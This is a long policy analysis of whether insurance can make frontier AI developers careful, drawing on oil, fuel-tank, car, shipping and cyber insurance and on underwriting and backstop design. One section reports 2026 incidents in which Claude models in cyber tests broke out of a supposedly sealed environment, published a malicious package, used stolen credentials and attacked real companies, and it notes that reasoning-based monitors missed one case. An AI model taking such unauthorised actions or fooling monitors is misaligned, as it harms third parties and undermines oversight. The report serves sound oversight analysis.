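The evidence is better where some firms had cover and others didn't, or where the rules changed. In Texas, for example, small oil and gas producers could drill, leave polluted wells behind and go bankrupt, which made them judgment-proof. The state then began requiring producers to post financial security, typically a bond from a company that would pay for the clean-up if the producer didn't.

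Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) examines the effects of the requirement. Some producers left the business, mostly small ones with poor environmental records, and pollution fell. The largest producers, which could already pay for their own damage, carried on much as before. The requirement worked partly by removing firms that could operate only by leaving others to pay for their damage. A similar requirement would probably do the same among small AI developers, but it is less likely to change a company the size of Alphabet.

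American owners of petrol stations must show that they could pay to clean up a leak from their underground fuel tanks. Many states set up cleanup funds that charged every owner a flat fee, however old the tank. When Michigan closed its fund to new claims, owners had to buy private insurance at prices that depended on the tank's age and condition, which gave them a reason to replace old tanks before they failed. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) found that leaks became less frequent after the switch.

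Tank insurance is the clearest case of risk-based premiums reducing accidents. An insurer can learn a tank's age, material and leak detection from a form and a visit, and these predict leaks well. Trout expects the opposite from the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which is funded mainly by a fixed tax per barrel, because a careful company pays the same tax as a careless one.

Trout also sees a wider pattern in studies of environmental insurance. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes increased the pollution or reduced it only slightly, while insurance against oil spills and tank leaks reduced accidents. He takes this as support for insuring AI catastrophes. But a leaking tank costs a tiny fraction of $100 million, and leaks are common enough for insurers to learn which tanks fail, so the tank studies are weak evidence about disasters that insurers have never seen.

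### Cars and ships

The main evidence that insurance can increase deaths comes from compulsory car insurance. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) compared American states as they changed their insurance laws, and found that traffic deaths rose as more drivers bought cover. Trout calls this strong evidence of moral hazard. Other studies have compared states where each driver's own insurer pays for injuries with states where victims sue the driver at fault, and have found no conclusive difference in accident rates.

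In a 2021 study by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman, drivers who let an insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were safer than other drivers to begin with, and became 30% safer once monitoring started.

Insurers have also pushed for safer cars. They fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new models and publishes the results, and they lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory. Because insurers share the institute's costs, none has to pay alone for research that also helps its rivals. Car insurance may therefore have made cars considerably safer while making drivers somewhat less careful. An AI developer builds the model and often runs it too, so it can be in the position of both carmaker and driver.

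Shipowners have run their own mutual insurers since 1855. Afroze (2026) explains in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* that a British law of 1854 exposed shipowners to claims for injured crew and passengers and for damaged property, which ordinary marine insurers didn't want to cover. Today twelve of these mutuals, called protection and indemnity clubs, insure more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. The clubs share any claim above $10 million, buy reinsurance for claims up to $3.1 billion, and can call on their members for up to about $9 billion in total.

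Afroze argues that members of shipowners' mutual insurance clubs have a reason to prevent accidents because everyone pays for each loss. But that incentive is weak in a large club, since a shipowner in a club of 1,000 equal members pays only 0.1% of its own claim. The clubs influence safety mostly through their conditions of membership. Owners must meet safety requirements and train their crews, and a club can raise the fees of those who don't or refuse to cover them. The incentive from sharing losses would be stronger in a mutual of five equal AI developers, since each would bear 20% of every loss.

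Afroze credits the clubs with substantial improvements in safety at sea, but gives no accident figures. The clubs insure nearly every large ship, so there are few uninsured ships for comparison.

### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance began in the early 2000s, after California passed the first American law requiring companies to disclose breaches of personal data. The disclosures led to class actions, and insurers sold cover against them. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to make the market grow faster. Officials hoped that insurers would use claims to learn which defences worked and give discounts for them, as fire insurers do for sprinklers.

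Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that cyber insurance did not make companies more secure. Insurers lacked data because companies didn't have to report most attacks and preferred to hide them. The data they did have quickly went out of date, since attackers changed their methods whenever defences improved. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers so badly that they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

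Insurers also had trouble judging each customer's security. Most relied on long questionnaires, and the answers could be true but misleading. A company could say it used multi-factor authentication, for example, even if some old accounts lacked it. Premiums therefore depended mostly on revenue and industry, and a customer that improved its security paid about the same as before.

Insurers could have made better safety checks, but competition discouraged them. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how brokers and customers pressed insurers to keep assessments light. An insurer that sent engineers to inspect a customer risked losing that customer to a rival that only required a form.

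After an attack, the lawyers whom insurers supplied sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place. This could leave both the customer and the insurer uninformed, so the insurer paid the claim without learning which defence had failed.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same result from AI insurance. Companies rarely have to report AI incidents, experts don't agree on which safeguards work, and an insurer may never discover that an attacker used AI. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather governments required reporting, testing and audits, although they accept that regulators would face many of the same difficulties. Congress didn't pass a law requiring reports of cyber incidents until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting.

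Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* defends cyber insurance by crediting insurers' caution in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that insurers often required it, but question whether insurers knew it was the right thing to require or checked that customers had set it up properly. Neither side compares insured companies with similar uninsured ones, which would be the best way to settle the dispute.

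Trout, replying to Schwarcz and Wolff on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, argues for intervention rather than "blind optimism". He finds that cyber insurers have at least priced the market as a whole well. In 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, they paid out 32.4% of their premiums in claims and related costs, below the 40–60% that insurers typically aim for. This is limited evidence of good pricing, because much of the insured loss from NotPetya fell on property policies, including the drug company Merck's $1.4 billion claim.

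Trout blames cyber insurers' heavy losses in 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the start of the ransomware surge to 2019, before the pandemic. In any case, an insurer can collect enough premiums overall to cover its losses without giving any customer a reason to improve security. Trout concedes that total premiums and losses are weak evidence of how well insurers price individual customers.

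Recent evidence mostly supports the sceptics' doubts about whether insurers check customers' safety practices, and the defenders' expectation that the market will grow. CSIS wrote in 2026 that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify what customers told it. An IBM study from 2025 found that 13% of companies surveyed had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and that 97% of those lacked proper controls on access to their AI systems. The basic practices that insurers are supposed to have spread had evidently not reached these systems, though the study doesn't show which companies were insured. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey and Abraham expect AI cover to grow as cyber cover did. Cyber insurance is now a $16.5 billion business in the United States.

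### Can insurers act as regulators?

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers do much of what a regulator does, because they set standards, inspect, reward good conduct and investigate accidents. Kenneth Abraham disputes this. He is optimistic about the supply of AI cover, but is a leading sceptic about whether insurance reduces harm.

Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers gain from preventing accidents, even though accidents are the reason people buy insurance. Once an insurer has sold a policy at a fixed price, it keeps whatever it saves by preventing a claim. Lower risk also lets it charge less and win customers, and the customers willing to take precautions are usually the ones it wants.

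Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that competition takes away much of this gain. Suppose an insurer spends $1 million on safety advice that cuts a customer's expected claims by $600,000 a year. At renewal, a rival that spent nothing can offer the safer customer a lower price. If the customer leaves after a year, the first insurer has lost $400,000 on the advice. Abraham and Schwarcz also object to counting deductibles as a tool of regulation, since a deductible is the part of the loss that isn't insured.

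Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found in 2006 that insurers of company directors often did little to prevent misconduct. Shauhin Talesh found in 2015 that insurers covering discrimination claims mostly taught employers how to avoid lawsuits rather than how to treat employees better.

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that mutuals and specialist insurers can reduce losses, and most of the success stories involve these insurers. A monopoly insurer doesn't lose its safer customers to competitors, and a study of Swiss housing insurance found that monopoly insurers invested more in prevention. ANI also has no competitors for liability cover.

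### Which of these conditions does frontier AI meet?

The successes and failures above have several conditions in common:

| Condition | Where it mattered | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Few, large policyholders | ANI can inspect every site; cyber insurers send forms | Met |
| A loss that would hurt the insurer | Nuclear accidents | Met if limits are high |
| No rival offering lighter checks | ANI, NEIL | Depends on the design |
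| Signs of risk that an outsider can check | Fuel tanks, monitored drivers | Mostly unmet |
| Risk that changes slowly | Reactors, unlike cyberattacks | Unmet |
| Clear responsibility for harm | Price-Anderson | Unmet under current American law |
| A regulator that can stop a careless firm | The NRC | Unmet in the United States, where developers need no licence |
| Little profit from taking risks | Utilities with regulated revenue | Unmet |

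Insurers can afford to pay close attention when they have few policyholders. A $500,000 inspection is a tiny fraction of a $2 billion policy but half of a $1 million one. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get far more attention from insurers than smaller ones.

Novelty is a smaller obstacle to insurance than it first appears. Nuclear insurers started with almost no record of accidents and still have very little. Insurers have generally done worse with risks they hadn't considered than with rare ones they had. Life insurers had modelled epidemics and came through the pandemic fairly well, while business-interruption insurers hadn't foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Before September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Experts have already described many ways AI could cause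 a disaster, so insurers at least know what to ask about.

Fast technological change is harder to overcome. A reactor changes little between inspections, and Reddy adds that physics limits the ways it can fail. A frontier AI developer may replace its main model several times during a one-year policy. Trout's 2024 paper claimed that none of the usual obstacles to regulation by insurers would arise with AI catastrophes. But the obstacles it considered, such as rivals copying safety advice, come from competition, and removing competition wouldn't slow the technology down.

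Taylor and Wolak's comparison of nuclear power with banking suggests another difficulty, which is that AI developers may not police one another as reactor owners do. They argue that reactor owners do so because the public could get its electricity elsewhere, whereas banks don't because governments regard finance as essential and an accident at one bank is unlikely to close the rest. They add that regulated prices limit what a reactor owner can gain by taking risks. AI developers are closer to banks on both counts, since their profits have no such limit and, as Trout notes, American administrations of both parties increasingly treat their industry as critical to security and the economy.

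After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, *Safety is not proprietary*, from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, called on the oil industry to transform its safety culture alongside more effective government oversight. Bill Reilly, the commission's co-chair, had said that any new body modeled on INPO, the nuclear power industry's self-regulatory organization, would have to come in addition to strong federal regulation.

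## How could an underwriter check what an AI developer is doing?

Insurers have learned to inspect reactors and fuel tanks, but frontier AI changes faster, and developers hold nearly all the evidence about how their models behave. An underwriter would depend on the developer's disclosures, tests by outsiders and whatever the policy lets the insurer demand later.

### Before the policy starts

Insurance law already requires applicants to reveal what they know. Under Britain's Insurance Act 2015, a business must disclose every material circumstance that its senior managers know about or that a reasonable search would reveal, or at least enough to prompt a careful insurer to ask more. A circumstance is material if it would influence whether a prudent insurer offers cover, or on what terms. California's Insurance Code is harsher on honest mistakes and lets an insurer cancel a policy even over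 unintentional concealment.

Suppose a British developer buys $2 billion of cover for $100 million without disclosing a worrying test result. If it withheld the result deliberately, the insurer can cancel the policy, keep the premium and refuse every claim. If it made an honest mistake, and the insurer would otherwise have charged $160 million, the insurer owes only 100/160 of any claim, or $1.25 billion on a $2 billion loss. But the duty to disclose covers only information that exists, so a developer can avoid disclosing a danger by never running the test that would reveal it.

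Insurers also send questionnaires. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests asking whether an AI agent acts or only recommends, how often staff override it, and whether the person in charge of AI risk can explain basic safeguards. One of these is the "rule of two", which limits an agent to two of three powers: reading untrusted material, seeing private data, and communicating externally or making important changes. An agent with all three could read a malicious email, follow instructions hidden in it and send out confidential files.

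A questionnaire is cheap and can reveal what a developer doesn't know, but the insurer may not discover a wrong answer until the developer files a claim. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked an American court to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the company agreed to give up the policy.

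An audit lets an underwriter rely on an outsider's findings instead of the applicant's own account. The AIUC-1 standard, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, has more than 50 controls covering areas such as security, reliability and privacy. To stop an agent inventing facts, for example, it prescribes citations that users can see and filters that check answers against sources. The international standard ISO 42001 doesn't mention invented facts. AIUC-1 certification also requires set scores in technical tests, which AIUC repeats every quarter. Outside firms, including the British standards body BSI, check the applicant's policies and procedures, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Kvist told Fortune that systems that pass could get better insurance terms, much as cars with airbags do.

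Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, identifies several weaknesses in the standard. It doesn't define "AI agent", so the company seeking a certificate decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. The company also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC itself writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Its founders reply that claims on badly certified agents would cost AIUC money. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of each claim AIUC itself pays.

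For a frontier developer, the bigger problem is that AIUC-1 is meant for businesses that build or use agents, and has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models. A certificate might show that a customer-service agent is well run, but not how the model's developer contains a new model during testing.

Independent tests come closer to showing an underwriter what a developer is doing. A tester can run a benchmark, which puts the same questions to many models, or measure how often a system fails at the work it will actually do. In red teaming, the tester tries to make the system misbehave. Testers need access, and the nonprofit METR has had more of it than most outsiders. METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on whether its models might commit sabotage, using an unredacted copy, an internal critique and sample test data. In May 2026, METR reviewed another Anthropic report,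 which argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. METR (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support this.

An underwriter could hire a reviewer to check a developer's reassurances before accepting them, but the developer could still choose which materials to share or train its model to do well on familiar tests. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not evaluate frontier models at all, because developers restricted access to the strongest ones and public benchmarks had become too easy. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, which METR (2026) calls evaluation awareness, so a good result may not predict how they behave elsewhere.

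### While the policy runs

The most useful thing an insurer could ask for during the year is the developer's incident log, including near misses. For a business that uses AI agents, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests getting such data from the model's supplier, which can see how often an agent makes payments or changes outside systems and how often safety filters block it. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor every agent a client runs, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

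Neither arrangement works as well for a frontier developer, because the policyholder itself would report the data. It could keep fewer logs, review only a sample of them, or move risky work to systems the policy doesn't mention.

The insurer would also need to know about new models. Weil's plan would require a new assessment after major changes, while the existing policy would cover ordinary updates. The length of task that agents can complete has been doubling about every four months, and at that rate agents could handle tasks eight times as long by the end of a one-year policy. A developer could avoid a new assessment by calling a new model an update, so the policy would need to base reassessment on something other than the model's name, such as the computing power used to train it. The policy would also have to cover models that the developer uses only internally, since a model can cause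 harm before its release.

ANI, the nuclear liability pool, sends engineers to inspect reactors, and an AI insurer could place its own engineers at a developer. The nearest precedent is an exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. According to METR, each company received a private report and could approve which non-public evidence became public, so an insurer would want the private report.

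Developers have a good reason to limit inspectors' access to their systems, because an inspector who can read a company's code can also leak it. A single insurer covering every developer would hold secrets from all of them, and in a mutual the inspectors might work for rivals. But a developer could also use trade secrecy as an excuse to keep inspectors away from the systems they most need to see.

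Besides inspecting a developer, an insurer can make cover depend on conditions. Aviation insurers have long required airworthy planes and qualified pilots. Under the Insurance Act 2015, breaking a promise in the policy (a "warranty") generally suspends cover until the policyholder remedies the breach. An AI policy might suspend cover whenever the developer tested an uncontained model.

Losing cover can stop an industry quickly. On 5 March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, insurers withdrew war-risk cover for the Strait of Hormuz, which made the passage too risky for shipowners, according to CSIS. That war was public, but an AI developer would usually know before its insurer that it had broken a condition of its policy. Suspending cover would also leave victims without the insurer's money when they are most likely to need it.

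Finally, the insurer could reset the premium with each model. Workers' compensation insurers do something similar when they estimate a company's payroll in advance and adjust the price at the end of the year. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that safety findings can lead to premium differences of up to about 40% in nuclear insurance and discounts of up to 25% in cyber insurance. A developer could release a model just after renewal to delay a price increase. If each newly discovered capability raised the price, the developer would also have a reason to look for fewer of them.

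### After a loss

An insurer can learn which safeguards failed by investigating an incident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends reconstructing each prompt, tool use and decision, then looking at why managers deployed the system as they did. By then, the environment the model ran in may no longer exist. For example, if an agent followed malicious instructions on someone else's web page, that page may have changed. If the developer kept poor logs, the insurer could have little evidence besides the developer's own account.

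Lawyers can also restrict what an insurer learns, as they did after some cyberattacks. American law often protects an investigation commissioned by a company's lawyers from being seen by the victims' lawyers, but the company can lose that protection by showing the report to an outsider, sometimes including an insurer. Even a developer willing to be open with its insurer might therefore share only a brief summary. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that governments change the rules on evidence so that companies have less reason to hide what they find.

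If the investigation shows that the developer broke a condition, the insurer may refuse to pay. But under British law, the insurer can't refuse because of certain broken conditions if the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred. For example, a developer that missed a deadline for fire-safety training would not lose cover for a cyberattack.

British motor insurance law generally makes the insurer pay injured people even when it could have refused the driver's claim, so that victims are not left unpaid. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the driver. A compulsory AI policy could work the same way, though recovering billions from a bankrupt developer would be difficult.

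An insurer that learns from one loss can warn its other clients. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a shared database of incidents, and CSIS wants the government to run one modelled on the confidential system through which American pilots report mistakes. The July report warns that claims data can take a year or more to affect underwriting, by which time AI may have changed. Developers would withhold embarrassing incidents if reporting them raised their premiums. An insurer could promise not to charge more for a near miss that the developer found and reported itself, but it would then have to set premiums without some of its best evidence about risk.

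### What an insurer could have seen in 2026

Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 show how these checks might have worked. Each happened during a cybersecurity test in which a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environments, had left the connection open.

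In one test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of code. In the hour or so before PyPI removed it, 15 real systems ran the package. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that company to get into more of its systems. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes both incidents.

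Questionnaires would have missed the problem, because Anthropic could have honestly answered that its tests were sealed off from the internet. Neither it nor Irregular knew otherwise. Waiting for claims would have failed too, since the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach before publishing had not noticed the break-ins. When Anthropic searched its own transcripts of 141,006 test runs, it found three of the incidents within a day.

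| When (2026) | What happened | What an underwriter would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | Automated review of every test transcript |
| From April | Three more models reached real targets | Proof that someone had checked each test environment's connections before use |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | A right to ask every insured developer to search its own records |
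| 23–24 July | Anthropic searched its transcripts and found three incidents | Immediate notice (Anthropic told the victims it could reach on 27 July and the public on 30 July) |
| August | Anthropic found the January incident while collecting transcripts for METR | The complete records, since Anthropic's first search had missed a set of them |
| September | Anthropic revised its explanation of the incidents | Independent access to the models and transcripts |

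A policy condition requiring a review of every test transcript would have helped most. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic had also relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since asked outside testers to check that each environment is sealed, confirm that the task is solvable, state which targets are off limits and monitor the model throughout. An insurer could include these requirements in a policy with little change to the wording.

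The missed January incident also makes a lack of known incidents weaker evidence of safety. In March, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It was referring to the released model, which had safeguards that the early test version lacked. An underwriter who relies on this kind of evidence still needs to know how thoroughly the developer has looked for incidents.

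Independent testing before release might not have helped either, because the testers would have needed to know which test to run. Anthropic's own audits had not led it to expect behaviour this serious. Its published safety reports had described milder cases of models explaining away inconvenient evidence and acting recklessly to finish a task, but it had never run a cyber test that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of being simulated with signs of being real. When it later built one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time.

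The cause was also harder to establish than it first appeared. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because Claude had repeatedly reasoned that the real internet was a simulation. In September, it said it should not have based such strong claims on the model's stated beliefs. It had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with clearer signs that its targets were real, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An insurer that settled a claim in August might have charged more for badly configured networks and missed the model's recklessness.

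In Anthropic's tests, its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Monitors that reviewed the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the situation as not real. An underwriter should therefore ask which past incidents a developer's monitors would have caught, not just whether it has monitors.

Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. This is close to the access an insurer would need, but Anthropic granted it voluntarily after the incidents. An insurer would need to write it into the policy beforehand.

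### Setting a price without past losses

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a formula for premiums that multiplies the size of a loss by its probability and by how much the policyholder uses AI. The insurer then adjusts for the system's safeguards, the industry and the risk of many clients suffering losses at once, and adds its profit. Insurers can often estimate the size of ordinary losses from similar accidents without AI, since a data breach, for example, costs much the same whether an employee or an AI agent caused it.

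The report would estimate probability from tests until claims data accumulate. If an agent mishandles 20 of 10,000 simulated refunds, an insurer can expect roughly 2 mistakes per 1,000 real refunds. This approach fails for rare events. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including a break-in.

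Insurers can estimate the probability of disasters that have never happened by asking experts, a method called expert elicitation. In a careful version, each expert gives a range for the probability and answers related questions whose answers the organisers already know. The organisers then give more weight to experts whose ranges proved reliable on the known questions. Trout has proposed using a survey of experts to set the fees on state cover.

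How an insurer combines experts' estimates can matter as much as the estimates themselves. Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of a disaster that would use up a $2 billion policy at 0.1%, 1% and 5%. Their ordinary average is about 2%, which makes the fair premium about $41 million. Their geometric mean, the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together, is about 0.8%, which makes it about $16 million. Neither method is obviously wrong, and insurers probably won't have the claims data to choose between them for years. An insurer would probably charge much more than either premium.

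Scenario modeling starts with a detailed description of a disaster and adds up what it would cost. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that the US government run such an exercise for AI every year, copying the "data call" in the Treasury's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. Congress created that program after the September 2001 attacks made terrorism cover hard to buy.

The Treasury writes a scenario and asks insurers what it would cost. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury gives insurers the exact location and the types of building affected, and tells them to assume that cloud services return within a week. Insurers estimate their own losses, including property damage and disability claims, and work out how much the government would have to pay. A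 contractor combines the answers so that the Treasury sees only anonymous totals. In an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, estimated losses exceeded $240 billion.

Insurers have had to take part since 2017, unless they earn less than $10 million in premiums from the relevant kinds of cover. At least 90% respond. By one estimate, more than 700 responded in 2017, compared with 57 firms in a similar exercise at Lloyd's of London in 2023. The whole terrorism program costs the government only $4–7 million a year to run.

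In an AI version of a terrorism scenario exercise, insurers might work out what would happen if a model shut down hospitals across several states. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the exercise would train insurers to think about unfamiliar disasters and show governments where precautions were needed. They also expect that estimating the costs would calm exaggerated fears. They accept that a terrorism scenario is narrow, whereas an AI disaster could be global or set off other disasters.

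A data call estimates the size of a loss but not its probability, so insurers would still need experts to estimate the probability. Insurers also report only on the policies they have sold. As more policies exclude AI, the reported loss from the same disaster would shrink even though the harm to the public had not changed, so an AI data call would have to ask about uninsured losses too. It would still be a cheap way to improve the estimates, and it doesn't require Congress to settle who should pay for a disaster.

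### What AI insurers sell now

Insurers already sell cover for less severe AI failures. The limits below are the most cover one client can buy, where that figure is public.

| Seller | What it covers | Published limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | An AI system performing worse than an agreed measure, such as its error rate | None found |
| Armilla, backed by two Lloyd's syndicates | Poor performance, invented facts and breaches of regulation | $25 million |
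| AIUC | Failures of AI agents | $50 million |
| Testudo | Lawsuits against businesses that use generative AI | None found |
| AXA XL (addition to a cyber policy) | Poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act, for companies that develop or deploy their own models | None found |
| CFC | AI risks written into existing policies for businesses | None found |

More insurers are offering AI cover. Munich Re has sold aiSure since 2018, and Testudo started in January 2026. CFC added AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June. *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026) reports that CFC added it to its intellectual property policy in September. Beazley, another London market insurer, now asks clients structured questions about how they govern AI before covering them. British insurers seem more willing than American ones to name AI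 as a covered risk, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

The highest published limit on these products is $50 million, which is half this report's $100 million threshold for an AI catastrophe and a fortieth of the $2 billion that Trout would require. Most buyers are businesses that use AI, not frontier developers. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, according to CSIS. The products are giving underwriters practice at judging safeguards, but the failures they cover are small and fairly common.

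Insurers can influence smaller companies. Trout, Dattani and Kvist point out in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that a start-up may need insurance to win a large customer, and may have to add safeguards to get it. A frontier developer with hundreds of millions of users doesn't need insurance to attract customers, so this pressure would be much weaker unless cover were compulsory.

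### Are insurers better judges than hired auditors?

Weil prefers insurers to hired auditors because an insurer pays for its own mistakes. His example is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. Fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they were paying when faulty wiring burned buildings down. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, and Weil thinks this still works because a faulty toaster mostly endangers the people who buy it. Much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people who don't buy it, so its customers won't demand strict auditors.

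An insurer could get an auditor's expertise by hiring the same specialists, or by paying an independent firm that reported to the insurer instead of the developer. METR's reviews suggest how useful this could be, since METR has criticised Anthropic's reasoning even though it depends on Anthropic for access. An insurer could make that access a condition of cover.

Schwarcz and Wolff found that competition kept cyber insurers' checks light, which is the main reason to doubt that insurers would check AI developers closely. Under Weil's plan, developers would still choose their insurers, and a lax insurer of rare disasters might profit for years before its first large claim.

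Weil warns that bearing risk is necessary but not sufficient for good checking, and he says policies should leave developers with part of each loss. A legal minimum for inspections would also help, because insurers could no longer win business by skipping them. Trout's proposal for a single insurer would remove that incentive. Connecticut will try out a system in which developers choose their auditors, under a law passed in spring 2026 that lets the state approve up to five organisations to certify AI systems. A certificate would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

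Developers can treat safety as a checklist whether an auditor or an insurer checks their work. Weil objects to laws that protect certified developers from lawsuits because the developers would do only what earned the certificate. A premium discount can have the same effect. Suppose an insurer takes $5 million off the premium for a documented safety process that costs $1 million and prevents no accidents. It offers no discount for a $20 million safeguard that would prevent $30 million of expected claims, because it can't verify the safeguard. A fully insured developer would gain $4 million by buying the documented process and lose $20 million by buying the safeguard.

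The insurer would want to fix this because it would be paying the extra $30 million in claims, whereas an auditor would collect the same fee either way. It could give discounts for results, such as how a model behaves in tests the developer hasn't seen, and vary those tests after reading the incident logs. Secret tests are harder to prepare for, but a developer that doesn't know what earns a discount has less reason to spend money trying to get one. An insurer would probably need both a published list of minimum safeguards and unannounced tests.

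## Who pays when the loss is larger than insurers can cover, and what does that do to care?

In 2025 OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of insurance against new AI risks, though sources disagreed about the figure (Semafor, *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims*, 2025, citing the Financial Times). That would be about 0.5% of the $60 billion investors had put into the company by then. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits that insurers wouldn't fully cover.

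Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its initial public offering, filed on 26 October 2026, that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for liabilities from AI incidents (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It added that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm (reported in EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

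*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus spends more than 90 pages on risks, though companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable danger. But *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance didn't fully cover the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a far smaller loss than an AI catastrophe could cause. Anthropic has also given some uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit.

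Anthropic could pay much more from its own funds. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calculates that it has $131 billion on hand (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) and puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Some of these commitments require minimum payments even if Anthropic loses customers, as it might after a disaster, so victims would compete with other creditors for the money.

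American property and casualty insurers hold about $1.1 trillion of surplus, the capital left after setting aside what they expect to owe. Trout estimates that this surplus backs $30–45 trillion of cover on houses, cars, businesses and everything else. A $200 billion AI loss would use up 18% of the surplus. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Covid-19 cost the United States more than $10 trillion in direct health-related losses alone, about nine times the surplus.

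Catastrophe bonds can draw on global capital markets, which are far larger than the insurance industry, but the AI bonds proposed so far would start at no more than $500 million.

### What an expected rescue does to care

If a loss exceeds the money available to cover it, the victims bear the rest unless the government pays. Trout argues that a government can't credibly promise to stay out, because it won't abandon a vital industry or leave disaster victims with nothing. Companies know this, so they have less reason to avoid the disaster. Economists call this effect charity hazard.

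Suppose an insurer covers a developer that has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. If the insurer had to pay for the whole loss, the fair premium would be $100 million a year. If the government pays for losses above $10 billion, the fair premium falls to $10 million, because it leaves out the other $90 billion. A safeguard that eliminated the risk would then be worth $100 million a year to society but would save the developer only $10 million.

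An insurer with only $10 billion would charge about the same with or without a backstop for losses above that amount, because it would go bankrupt before paying them. A backstop therefore reduces care only slightly when it covers losses that no private firm could have paid. It reduces care more when it starts low enough to cover losses that the developer or its insurer could have paid.

The developer in the earlier illustration had $20 billion of assets and could halve a 1% yearly risk of disaster. Suppose it has no private insurance and a government backstop pays whatever it owes above $5 billion. The table shows what the developer would gain each year from halving the risk, under several versions of the backstop.

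| Backstop | $15 billion disaster | $200 billion disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | $75 million | $100 million |
| Free, with no cap | $25 million | $25 million |
| Free, but the government pays at most $10 billion | $25 million | $100 million |
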